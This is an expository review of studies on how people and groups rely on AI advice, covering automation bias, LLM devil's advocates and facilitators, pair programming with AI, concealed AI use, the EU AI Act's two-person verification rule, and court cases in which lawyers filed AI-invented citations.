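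Groups whose members judged cases differently followed the tool less often. Before the experiment, participants had judged eight cases alone, which showed how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each of them. In 13 groups, even the two most similar members leaned in opposing directions. These groups followed the tool 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups (p = 0.03), but they were not significantly more accurate.

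This comparison was exploratory, and group size may have distorted it. A group counted as mixed only if every pair of its members differed, which is less likely in a group of three than in a group of two, so mixed groups were probably smaller on average.

### How people divided credit and blame

After the last case, participants learned which decisions had been right. They used a pie chart to divide the credit or blame between themselves, the tool and any teammates. Chiang and colleagues then compared each slice with an equal share, a half for people working alone and a third for people in groups.

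For correct decisions, people working alone gave themselves 1.10 times an equal share of the credit, compared with 1.01 times for group members. The tool's credit rose from 0.89 times an equal share when people worked alone to 0.96 times in groups. These differences are small, and they are less certain than the statistical tests indicated, because the tests treated each person's several ratings as independent.

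For wrong decisions, the same measure showed no significant difference. But an equal share is smaller in a group, so each member accepted about a third less of the total blame than someone working alone. This could be diffusion of responsibility, or it could reflect the extra slice in the chart. People filled in the chart after learning the outcome, so it can't show whether they felt less obliged to be careful while deciding.

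### Reasons for caution

Assignment to the two conditions was not fully random. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 had been assigned to groups but moved to the solo condition after waiting too long for teammates. These 22 may have differed from the rest, for example in when they took part, and there were enough of them to distort the results somewhat.

COMPAS is also old and weak by current standards. It gave predictions without reasons, and its accuracy on these cases was close to chance. Workers in a pilot study did no better without it, answering correctly only 47.5% of the time. Group members therefore had little knowledge to share, which may have made the tool's answer unusually attractive. A current AI system would give better answers, but it would also give fluent explanations when it was wrong.

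Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite pattern with logic puzzles. They had 22 students work alone and 24 work in groups of four, all advised by a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of 19 puzzles. Everyone answered privately before seeing its advice. The groups were less likely than people working alone to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Groups that saw the advice before their discussion got 79% of the puzzles right, groups that talked first got 75%, and people working alone got 69%.

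The sample included only six groups (some of the paper's statistics imply seven), so this is weak evidence. But a difference between the tasks could explain the conflict. Someone who solves a puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, whereas nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. The analyst and her colleague are like the puzzle solvers when they discuss a wrong total, but closer to the groups judging defendants when they discuss why claims rose.

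### Seeing another opinion without having to agree

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied what happens when people see someone else's answer but don't have to discuss it or agree. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave a recommendation for each review and was right on 15 of them. Some workers also saw the answer of a peer who had judged the review earlier without seeing the recommendation. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI model often (77% of the time), about half the time or seldom (30%).

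Seeing peers' answers reduced over-reliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations and increased under-reliance by 0.14 to 0.22. Both changes were largest with peers who seldom agreed with the AI model. Accuracy did not change significantly. People took slightly longer over each review when the peers agreed with the AI model half the time or less, but they may have spent the extra time reading the second answer rather than checking.

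With the peers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. At those rates, showing a peer's answer improves accuracy only if the AI model is right less than about 66% of the time. If the model is more accurate than that, the extra correct answers people reject outnumber the extra errors they catch.

The peers were not very accurate either. Those who agreed with the AI model most often were right on about 72% of the reviews, but when they disagreed with it, they were wrong 57% of the time. The peers who agreed least often were wrong in 74% of their disagreements. A reader who took each disagreement as a sign that the AI model was wrong would usually have been mistaken.

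A second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same answers as coming from either another worker or another AI model. The label did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI recommendation. People seem to have responded to the answer itself, so a human partner may not be necessary for this effect. But unlike the analyst's colleague, the peers could not see or judge what anyone did with their answers.

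These results are compatible with the finding that groups follow an AI more. An independent opinion can reveal a disagreement and leave one person to decide what to do about it. A group that must agree has to resolve the disagreement, and adopting the AI's answer is an easy way to do so. However, the two experiments also used different tasks and tools, so the need to agree may not explain the difference in results. A direct test would let the members of every group see each other's private answers but require only half the groups to agree.

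### Distrust and discrimination

Over-reliance can fall because people distrust an AI system more and reject more of its answers, right or wrong, or because they get better at spotting its wrong answers and reject more of those while still accepting the right ones. To tell which has happened, researchers need to compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

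| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, alone | 63% | 53% | 10 points |
| Reoffending, in a group | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| Film reviews, no second opinion available | 79% | 61% | 18 points |
| Film reviews, asked for a second opinion at least once | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

In the reoffending experiment, groups trusted the tool more than people working alone did, but they were no better at telling when it was right. In the first film-review experiment, a disagreeing peer made people less likely to follow the AI model, whether it was right or wrong. Even when a peer agreed with a wrong recommendation, people followed it less than those who saw no peer's answer. This looks more like general distrust than an ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that people judged the AI model by how often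 peers agreed with it overall, instead of working out who was right about each review.

The last two rows of the table come from a third experiment with 336 participants, some of whom could request a peer's answer. The acceptance rates for right recommendations are inferred from the experiment's published accuracy figures. Of the participants who could request answers from peers who usually agreed with the AI model, 31 did so at least once. These 31 followed far fewer wrong recommendations than similar people without that option, and about as many right ones.

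This is the best evidence in these experiments that people got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but it is tentative. The analysis was exploratory, and people who choose to ask may be more careful to begin with. Their accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%), and most people never asked. Those who asked and saw answers from peers who seldom agreed with the AI model rejected more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

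Acceptance rates can also mislead, because people often agree with an AI system without being influenced by it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates separate rates for switching to right advice and to wrong advice. If the analyst and her colleague each noted their doubts before reading the AI system's conclusions, the firm could calculate these rates too.

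### Adding a devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a favoured view to test it. People in this role may argue unconvincingly or worry about being disliked, so Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than current ones, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*. They had 350 people in 120 groups judge defendants using a new prediction tool. Members made private predictions before seeing the tool's, and the majority's final answer counted, so groups did not have to reach a consensus.

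The devil's advocate challenged either the tool's prediction or the majority's first opinion. In some groups it raised objections only at the start, and in others it replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the tool throughout the discussion significantly raised accuracy compared with groups that had no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), or at most about 7 percentage points. The study compared four versions with the same control group, so this result could easily be due to chance.

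The groups' accuracy also rose mainly on the cases where the tool was more reliable. The researchers had trained it without data on Black defendants with few previous crimes, and it was right on only 37.5% of those cases, compared with 62.5% of the others. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions.

Groups with the most effective version wrote about 200 more words than the control groups. They also rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than the control groups did (3.8 against 4.4 out of 5). An employer who chose a version based on staff preference might therefore drop the one that helped most.

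An AI devil's advocate might also help junior staff who hesitate to contradict a manager. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior group member said it had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought it wasn't worth the energy if the decision would be the same anyway. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) also tested a system that received arguments privately from a less powerful member and presented them as its own. This kept the member anonymous but often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied.

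Dissent among several AI advisers can have a similar effect. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people, each working alone, make predictions with advice from one, three or five AI models. Three advisers improved accuracy compared with one, but five gave no further benefit. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. A second AI system that sometimes contradicts the first might therefore help the analyst and her colleague more than a panel would.

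### Language models that guide the discussion

A language model can also help a group without recommending an answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups whose members held different information shared 2.9 more facts on average when a language model guided their discussion than when nobody guided it (d = 0.61). But *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

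Córdova and colleagues tried a more active facilitator with 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member knew some facts that the others did not, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. GPT-5 followed the chat and, when it judged that a message would help, summarised the discussion, encouraged a quiet member to speak or argued against an emerging consensus. It had no information about the candidates' ratings or which one was best.

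All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the facilitator and 56.5% of groups with it. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Members disclosed significantly more of their private facts about the best candidate only when it wrote to the whole group (2.3 facts, compared with 1.7 without it).

Much of the improvement came from groups agreeing more often. The published odds ratios imply that 23 of the 46 groups without the facilitator voted unanimously, compared with 75 of the 92 groups with it. The facilitator seems to have turned many split votes into agreement on the right candidate, but the share of all groups that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose, from 17% to 25%. It did not make unanimity a much better sign that a group was right, since the share of unanimous groups that chose the right candidate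 rose only from 65% to 69%.

The facilitator did not have the answer, which may have helped, because members who disagreed could not settle the matter by adopting the AI's choice. The analyst and her colleague could do that, since the draft in front of them already contains an answer. No experiment described here has tested whether this kind of facilitator also helps groups that can already see an AI recommendation.

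## Using AI where a partner can see it

In most of the arrangements so far, the analyst's colleague could see no more than the errors she had found. Suppose the insurance firm now gives them a shared workspace where each can read the other's prompts to the AI system and see which passages the other accepts unchanged.

There is a good case that this would make her more careful. An unchecked figure seldom gets her into trouble, because it is probably right, and if it is wrong, the error may be found months later, when nobody remembers who let it through. But if her colleague watches her accept a page of AI text after four seconds, she looks careless immediately, whether or not the page contains an error. Expecting individual feedback later was enough to stop people loafing in the control-room experiments, and a colleague watching her work can judge her much sooner.

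Holstein and colleagues' model of reliance can show how large this cost would have to be. In the earlier example, relying on a colleague who would catch 70% of her errors led the analyst to accept answers from an AI system up to about 33 percentage points less accurate than herself. Suppose that accepting an answer unchecked in front of him also costs her r in standing. She then accepts it whenever

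P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ − r) / ((1 − s)(γ + β)),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI system and she are right, λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ + β is what depends on getting it right, and s is the share of her errors that he would catch. The cost to her standing exactly cancels her reliance on him when r = sλ. With s at 70%, the embarrassment must be worth 70% of the effort she would save. If it is worth more than all of that effort, she will reject answers even from an AI system that is slightly more accurate than she is.

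In the model, she loses standing only for accepting answers unchecked. But her colleague may think less of her for using AI at all. That would give her a reason to use AI less or to hide that she uses it, but not to check its output more carefully.

### Student programmers with shared and personal assistants

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, by Taufiq Daryanto and colleagues, comes closest to testing this. The researchers recruited 10 pairs of computer science students who already knew their partners. Each student had 17 minutes for each of three programming tasks, done over Zoom. An AI assistant running on the language model GPT-4.1-mini followed their code and conversation, answered questions and offered hints when they went quiet.

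For one task, each student worked alone with the assistant. For another, the partners shared a code editor and an assistant, and both could see every question and reply. For the remaining task, they shared an editor, but each had a personal assistant whose messages the other could not see. When students worked together, only one typed at a time, while the other followed along. The researchers varied the order of the three arrangements.

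| | Alone with AI | Partner and shared AI | Partner and personal AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions before using them (out of 7) | 2.80 | 6.05 | 2.60 |
| Code written by the AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| AI suggestions used or discussed | 83.1% | 67.2% | 45.0% |
| Found the AI disruptive (out of 7) | 6.01 | 2.71 | 6.18 |
| Subtasks completed, out of three | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

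The share of AI-written lines, meaning those pasted or retyped in full from a suggestion, was much lower when students had a partner. Several students gave reasons that fit the case for making AI use visible. One said that with someone watching their prompts, they would "try to understand the code first" instead of just pasting it. Another did not want a partner to look down on them for relying on AI. The first reason would lead to more checking, but the second could simply lead to less use of AI.

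One pair was an exception, with AI writing 56% of their final code. One partner said they asked AI out of habit, and in the recording the two hardly talked to each other. If both partners rely heavily on AI, neither has much reason to feel embarrassed about it in front of the other.

The table's figures of 1.4% and 1.2% are estimates from a statistical model, not simple averages, and are better read as describing a typical pair. If the ten pairs wrote similar amounts of code, this pair alone would bring the simple average for its arrangement to at least 5.6%.

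### Why students used less AI-written code

Daryanto and colleagues suggest that students used less AI-written code because they felt accountable to their partners. Felt responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because AI-written code fell just as much with personal assistants, where students felt no more responsible than when they worked alone.

Students' concern about how copying would look to their partner might still explain the drop, even if they felt no more obliged to understand the AI's suggestions. The partners shared an editor even when they had personal assistants, so if a student pasted ten lines at once, the other could see it.

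A simpler explanation is that a partner is another source of help. Pairs asked for information 17 to 19 times per task on average, but they could ask each other as well as the assistant. Research on working programmers also suggests that people use AI less when they work with a partner. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a finding that developers use AI to speed up solo work but may see it as an interruption when they program with a partner. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which researchers noted that developers rarely used AI assistants while working in pairs.

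The students' ratings are consistent with this. When working with a partner, they found personal assistants very disruptive and used or discussed fewer than half of the suggestions. They found the assistant almost as disruptive when they worked alone, but they used 83% of its suggestions. Disruption may therefore discourage people from using AI mainly when they have somebody else to talk to.

The best sign that visibility made students think harder is that they gave reasons for their proposals more often. They did so in 5.3% of their remarks with the shared assistant, 2.6% with personal assistants and none when working alone. The last figure means little, because someone working alone has nobody to give reasons to. But students had a partner in both other arrangements, and they gave reasons twice as often when both could see the same suggestions. These remarks came from only ten pairs, so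 a few talkative pairs could have produced much of the difference.

Using less AI output is also different from checking it. A student who pastes ten lines and tests each one has checked more AI output than a student who ignores the assistant. The researchers planted no errors in the suggestions and did not measure how many mistakes students caught, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of how well students detect errors, alone or in pairs. Pairs completed no more subtasks than students working alone, even though each pair put two people's time into the work.

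The size of the drop is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the share of AI-written code among students working alone runs from 4.4% to 66.5%. Because every student tried all three arrangements, the comparison between arrangements is more precise than that interval suggests. But the statistical model apparently treated each line of code as a separate choice, which would make the drop look more certain than it is, because a student who copies a function takes many lines at once.

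The assistant was also unusual in that the researchers had instructed it to give hints and withhold full solutions, so students had less to copy than they would with most coding tools. All three arrangements used this assistant, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the effect of a partner might be larger or smaller with an AI system that writes the whole program. Strangers might also have cared more or less about what their partner thought.

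On later tasks in the 90-minute session, students in every arrangement used more AI-written code and felt less responsible for understanding it. The researchers suggest that the students were getting used to the assistant and growing tired.

### What people have to answer for

Experiments on accountability can test more directly whether having to answer to somebody makes people careful, because the researchers decide who is accountable and for what. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants the same kind of simulated flight task as in Skitka's studies for NASA. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

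Both of these improve when people check the instruments. Holding people accountable for something else could make them check less. If the analyst's manager judges her by how quickly she finishes each report, accepting AI text unchecked makes her look good. A colleague who watches her work would help only if he cares more about accuracy than speed.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier experiments on accountability and automation: the one from 2000 and the one in which 52 students identified enemies with an automated aid. Wilkins also reviews older research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people who had to justify their judgements to others gave less weight to the first information they received. This effect might help the analyst, who reads the AI draft first.

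But Tetlock also found that some people who expected to justify their views to someone who disagreed changed their views instead of thinking harder. A partner who can see the work could therefore lead people to conform as well as to take more care. To keep her colleague's approval, the analyst may accept the AI system's figures if she knows he trusts it, or reject correct figures if she knows he distrusts it.

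Imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues, but pilots who felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors. They felt answerable for both their performance and how they used the automation. Careful checking may depend on feeling answerable for both, but the researchers could not test this because they did not create that feeling. A shared workspace makes that feeling more likely, because a colleague can see how the analyst reached an answer, even a correct one.

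Wilkins's own experiment had the opposite result, a change in behaviour but not in reported feelings. Forty people, with no authority figure supervising them, played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, while the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their own and the agent's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or how demanding they found the game. The game measured cooperation with a machine rather than checking, but it is another case in which self-reports did not reflect a change in behaviour.

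Reminding people that they are responsible seems to have little effect. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI tool. Stressing that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. The physicians who read that they alone were accountable for their diagnoses were also no more accurate than the control group. Reminders achieve less than an interview or a watching colleague, perhaps because they don't mean that anyone will look at the work.

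### Comparing human partners with AI assistants

If people scrutinise a colleague's suggestions more than an AI system's, a human partner might restore some of that scrutiny of AI output. Welter and colleagues compared the two kinds of partner by randomly assigning 19 students to work without AI in six pairs or alone with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as people type. The students had 45 minutes to complete missing functions in a password manager, and the seven working alone said their thoughts aloud.

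The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge. They noted whether each episode ended with the person understanding the answer or merely accepting it, with a remark such as "Fine with me". Students merely accepted the answer more than twice as often with Copilot as with a human partner, and they often assumed that Copilot's code would work.

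However, human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, while Copilot users averaged 18. If acceptance made up about twice as large a share of the Copilot episodes, each session contained roughly the same number of unexamined answers in both groups. The version of Copilot in the study also mostly just offered code, so students could not easily ask for an explanation. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how hard it was to question the tool, rather than how much students trusted it.

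The pairs had a human partner and no AI, so the comparison also changes two things at once. It shows how people treat suggestions from each source, but not whether a human partner makes them treat AI suggestions more carefully. Copilot also sometimes helped students work more carefully, for example by reminding them to save changes to the database.

By contrast, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that in code review at work, developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by human reviewers. Colleagues can read what reviewers and authors write, so developers may have been more selective out of concern for their standing. But the AI agents' suggestions may also have been worse, since those that developers adopted increased the code's size and complexity more than human suggestions did. The low adoption rate could also reflect general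 distrust of AI.

*Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured students' results, not how carefully they checked AI output. The study followed 39 students through six assignments in a web development course. Each student did two assignments with human teammates only, two with teammates and AI tools, and two alone with AI tools. Software graded the code by whether it produced the right output.

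The median score was 60 for teams with AI, 47 for teams without it and 33 for students working alone with AI. Only the difference between teams with AI and students working alone with AI was statistically significant. This suggests that a team using AI writes more working code than one person using it, but doesn't show that anyone became more careful. Lyu and colleagues did not compare the teams with nominal pairs, so the gain may come simply from having more than one person's attempt to choose from.

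The students' accounts also show that partners sitting side by side do not always see how the other uses AI. In some teams, one student wrote code while the other looked things up on a separate laptop. In another, one partner used a chatbot while the other used Copilot. These students shared responsibility for the program, but either could have copied an answer without the other noticing where it came from.

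### Hiding AI use from colleagues

If the analyst would lose standing by looking careless in front of a colleague, she has a reason both to check the AI system's work and to hide from him how she uses it.

Using AI can damage people's reputations even when the work is sound. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research showing that people who disclose their AI use can lose others' trust and seem less competent. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one developer who reviewed code by a colleague who used AI heavily said they trusted that colleague much less to know what the code did. This attitude gives colleagues a reason to hide their AI use, however carefully they check the output. Another developer would not trust an AI answer enough to "hang my reputation on it". That developer was worried about being wrong, which is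 a reason to check.

Many people hide their AI use. Most of the 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) hid theirs from classmates and instructors, and one switched browser tabs when a professor was near. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes someone who used AI openly with friends but kept quiet about it in the lab. Surveys can miss much of this hidden use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites a finding that people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's.

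People may be most likely to hide their AI use where a second check matters most. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, cites research showing that people hide AI use more often when a task is high-stakes or sensitive, or when others use it to judge them personally.

A colleague who doesn't know which passages an AI system wrote is less likely to look for the errors such systems tend to make, such as invented sources. The colleague may also have to do checking that the first person skipped. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites a survey of American desk workers in which 38% said they had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that somebody passes on. They estimated spending 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

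*The Fabricated Front* (2026) found that workers often concealed their AI use from managers and evaluators but were open with colleagues at their own level. Some of the students in *Stuck in a Spiral* were also comfortable using AI in front of close friends, or where other people were using it openly. This makes the effect of a shared workspace harder to predict. The analyst might let a colleague see all her prompts because he uses AI in the same way and won't think less of her. Her manager's opinion might make her more careful, but her manager is the person she is most likely to hide her prompts from.

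Hiding AI use can even encourage some checking. *The Fabricated Front* describes workers who look for invented facts before a client can find them, because an invented fact could reveal that they used AI. But workers mostly guard against signs of AI use that other people can detect. The analyst might therefore make sure that every cited report exists but leave in a real figure from the wrong year, because a human could have made that mistake too.

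If every prompt were visible, people could hide less, but they might also ask fewer useful questions. One student in the three-way programming experiment liked having a personal assistant because they could explore an idea before raising it with their partner. The analyst may be too embarrassed to ask the AI system what a basic insurance term means if her colleague can read the question, and she may then miss an error that depends on that term.

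## Two-person review of AI output in law and at work

The insurance firm could choose whether to use a second checker. An EU law will soon require one for some AI systems that identify people. American lawyers often work in teams, and judges expect whoever signs a court filing to take responsibility for its contents. But two people can be responsible for the same AI output without either checking it.

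### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies people by comparing their face, voice or another physical trait with a database. One example in the European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance is software that finds public figures in a media archive. The European Commission's *Recital 17* excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, for instance to unlock a phone.

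The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, bars an organisation using such a system from acting on a match unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second person where a mistake would do the most harm.

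No organisation has to follow the rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

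### What "separately" requires

The article does not define "separately". Read strictly, the word could mean that neither person may see the other's verdict before reaching their own. It could also mean, more loosely, that each person must verify the match, even if the second knows what the first decided.

The Act's preamble supports the looser reading. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

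Suppose a broadcaster's archive system matches a man in old protest footage to a well-known politician. The editor operating the system compares the faces and clicks "confirm". Her colleague sees her confirmation beside the match, glances at the faces and clicks too. The log contains two verifications, which may satisfy the rule even though the colleague mostly relied on the editor. She may have relied on him as well, since she knew nobody could use the match until he approved it. Hiding her verdict until he entered his own would stop him from copying it, as blinding does for radiologists, but the article does not clearly require this.

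Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The article has no equivalent provision about their reliance on each other.

The logging rules help a little because, under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must identify the people who took part in verifying the results. The editor and her colleague would be identifiable, but the minimum requirements don't include what each decided, how long they looked or whether one had seen the other's verdict. If a false match later came to light, the log might show only that both had been involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues more broadly that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people delegate and oversee work.

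The rule gives more protection the more independently the two people judge. The organisation acts on a match only if both confirm it. If each person accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get through. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get through. If the second person always copies the first, 20% get through, the same as with one person.

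Requiring both people to agree lets either one block a correct match. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, independently of the other, the organisation loses nearly 10% of them. The rule also offers no protection when the system makes an omission error by failing to recognise somebody, because there is no identification for a second person to verify.

### An outline passed between two law firms

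Court records show in more detail how several people can handle AI output without checking it. Since chatbots became common, lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing nonexistent judgments or attributing made-up quotations to real ones. In two American cases from 2025, the lawyers had to explain in sworn statements what each of them had done.

The first is Lacey v. State Farm, in which two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented a woman suing her insurer. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed to settle disputes over evidence, described the events in an order filed with the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

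A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a ten-page brief. He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody there asked. A K&L Gates associate turned the outline into a draft. He verified the cases he had found himself, but not those in the outline. He had worked at Ellis George, respected its standards and believed that its lawyers had already checked the citations.

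A K&L Gates partner read the draft and made general comments. By his account, the Ellis George lawyer then said Ellis George would finalise and file the brief. The partner "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include checking the citations. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the AI research before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

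Wilner could not verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. They sent a new version the same day, without those two errors but with about half a dozen others that came from the AI tools. The partner later explained that he had thought the problem was probably limited to the two Wilner had found. A second checker who sees the first one's marks may also assume that the first checker found every error.

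The remaining errors were not hard to find. After Wilner demanded an explanation, the partner checked every citation himself and within three days had listed ten that needed changing. The lawyers had missed the errors because they hadn't looked, so greater skill alone would not have helped.

It is still unclear who was in charge of the corrected version. Wilner wrote that K&L Gates had submitted it. The K&L Gates partner swore that the Ellis George lawyer had filed it, and that the K&L Gates associate had written an email to explain the errors.

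### Three lawyers at one firm

In Johnson v. Dunn, the firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes how five false citations ended up in two routine requests to the judge.

One lawyer drafted both documents and sent them to two supervising partners. The first partner added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them, which broke the firm's rules. The drafter, who didn't know about ChatGPT, checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the documents. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors added.

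The second partner, who led the group, did not read the first document. He skimmed the other and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes. He explained that he had read it less closely than he would have "if I was the sole reviewing attorney", because his colleague had already reviewed it.

This is a rare direct statement that having another reviewer made someone check less. However, he made it while explaining himself to a judge who could punish him. People are also often wrong about how others affect their behaviour, as the students in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment were. The judge also concluded from his testimony that it would have been extremely unusual for him to verify such a document, so he might have missed the false citations even as the only reviewer.

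Each document carried four lawyers' names, which made the review look more thorough than it was. Two people had worked on the first document and three on the second. One of the other named lawyers had received copies of the drafts but had not read them, and the drafter had added another's name by mistake.

### One checker for each citation

These cases look like diffusion of responsibility. The judge in Alabama described something close to it when she wrote that the three lawyers had simply believed the draft or "assumed that someone else would check on that". But most of what the lawyers described could also have come from an ordinary division of labour.

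The group leader said his team expected whoever added a citation to check that it was accurate. This rule saves time, but it gives each citation only one checker, however many lawyers read the document. When the partner who used ChatGPT skipped that check, nobody else was expected to make it. The associate in the Lacey case followed a similar rule when he verified his own cases and trusted those in the outline. Both he and the Alabama drafter may have felt fully responsible for their own parts.

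If two people share a check and each does less because of the other, the firm needs to make their individual effort visible. If nobody has the job of checking a colleague's additions, the firm needs to give someone that job. The insurance firm could make the same mistake if the analyst and her colleague each verified only the figures they had personally added to an AI draft, and nobody verified the figures the AI system had supplied.

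Trust in colleagues made the gap harder to notice. The K&L Gates lawyers had worked with the Ellis George lawyer for years, and the Alabama group leader said he had never known his partner, in over a decade, to add a citation without validating it. That trust may have been reasonable when lawyers found their citations in legal databases, but it was misplaced once a colleague had started using a chatbot without telling anyone.

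Seniority probably contributed too, since the Alabama drafter would have been checking his own supervisor's work. Butler Snow told the court the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even when it comes from someone senior. It also promised a new procedure requiring lawyers to confirm before filing that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The procedure will work better if it names the person who must check the citations in each document.

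### How judges divided the blame

The Alabama order also summarises how courts punished lawyers in similar cases, two of which are in the last rows of this table.

| Case | Who received a sanction | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Lacey v. State Farm | Both law firms, but no individual lawyer | $31,100 in total |
| Johnson v. Dunn | The partner who used ChatGPT, the drafter and the group leader, but not the firm | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to licensing authorities |
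| Wadsworth v. Walmart | Lawyers including some who had not seen the documents before filing | $1,000 to $3,000 |
| Versant Funding v. Teras | Lawyers including one who had no part in the AI-assisted drafting | $500 to $1,000 |

Wilner called the Lacey filing "a collective debacle" and accepted the individual lawyers' apologies. He held the two firms jointly liable for the money, disregarded the brief and denied the client's requests for evidence.

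The judge in Alabama assessed each lawyer separately. She did not sanction the firm, because it had warned its staff about AI since 2023, or the two named lawyers who had taken no part. The other three lawyers all received the same sanctions, although only one had used ChatGPT. In the Wadsworth case, the lawyers who had not seen the documents had let a colleague sign for them, and the court held that they could not delegate their duty to make sure the law was right.

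Individual sanctions remove one reason to check less, because each lawyer bears the full penalty instead of a share of it. But as in Cheng's free-rider model, a lawyer is still penalized only if everyone misses the error, so each can rely on the others to catch it. To discourage this, a firm would also need to give its lawyers individual feedback.

### Why the court cases cannot measure the effect

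Judges wrote these orders because every check before filing had failed. When a second lawyer notices an invented citation in a draft, the team deletes it and no court hears about it. The cases therefore cannot show how often a second lawyer catches AI errors, or whether the same lawyers would have been more careful working alone.

Even a complete list of filings with invented citations would not show whether teams or solo lawyers are more likely to file one, because it would leave out how many filings each group prepared with AI. Suppose that teams wrote 60 of every 100 filings on the list and solo lawyers wrote the other 40. Teams would be less likely than solo lawyers to file an invented citation if they wrote 80% of all filings prepared with AI, but more likely if they wrote 40%.

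The Alabama case provides some information about how often the team's habits led to false citations. Butler Snow hired another firm to verify the citations in federal cases in which any of the five named lawyers had appeared since April 2023. That firm's 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. Five errors in that many citations would be about one in 500.

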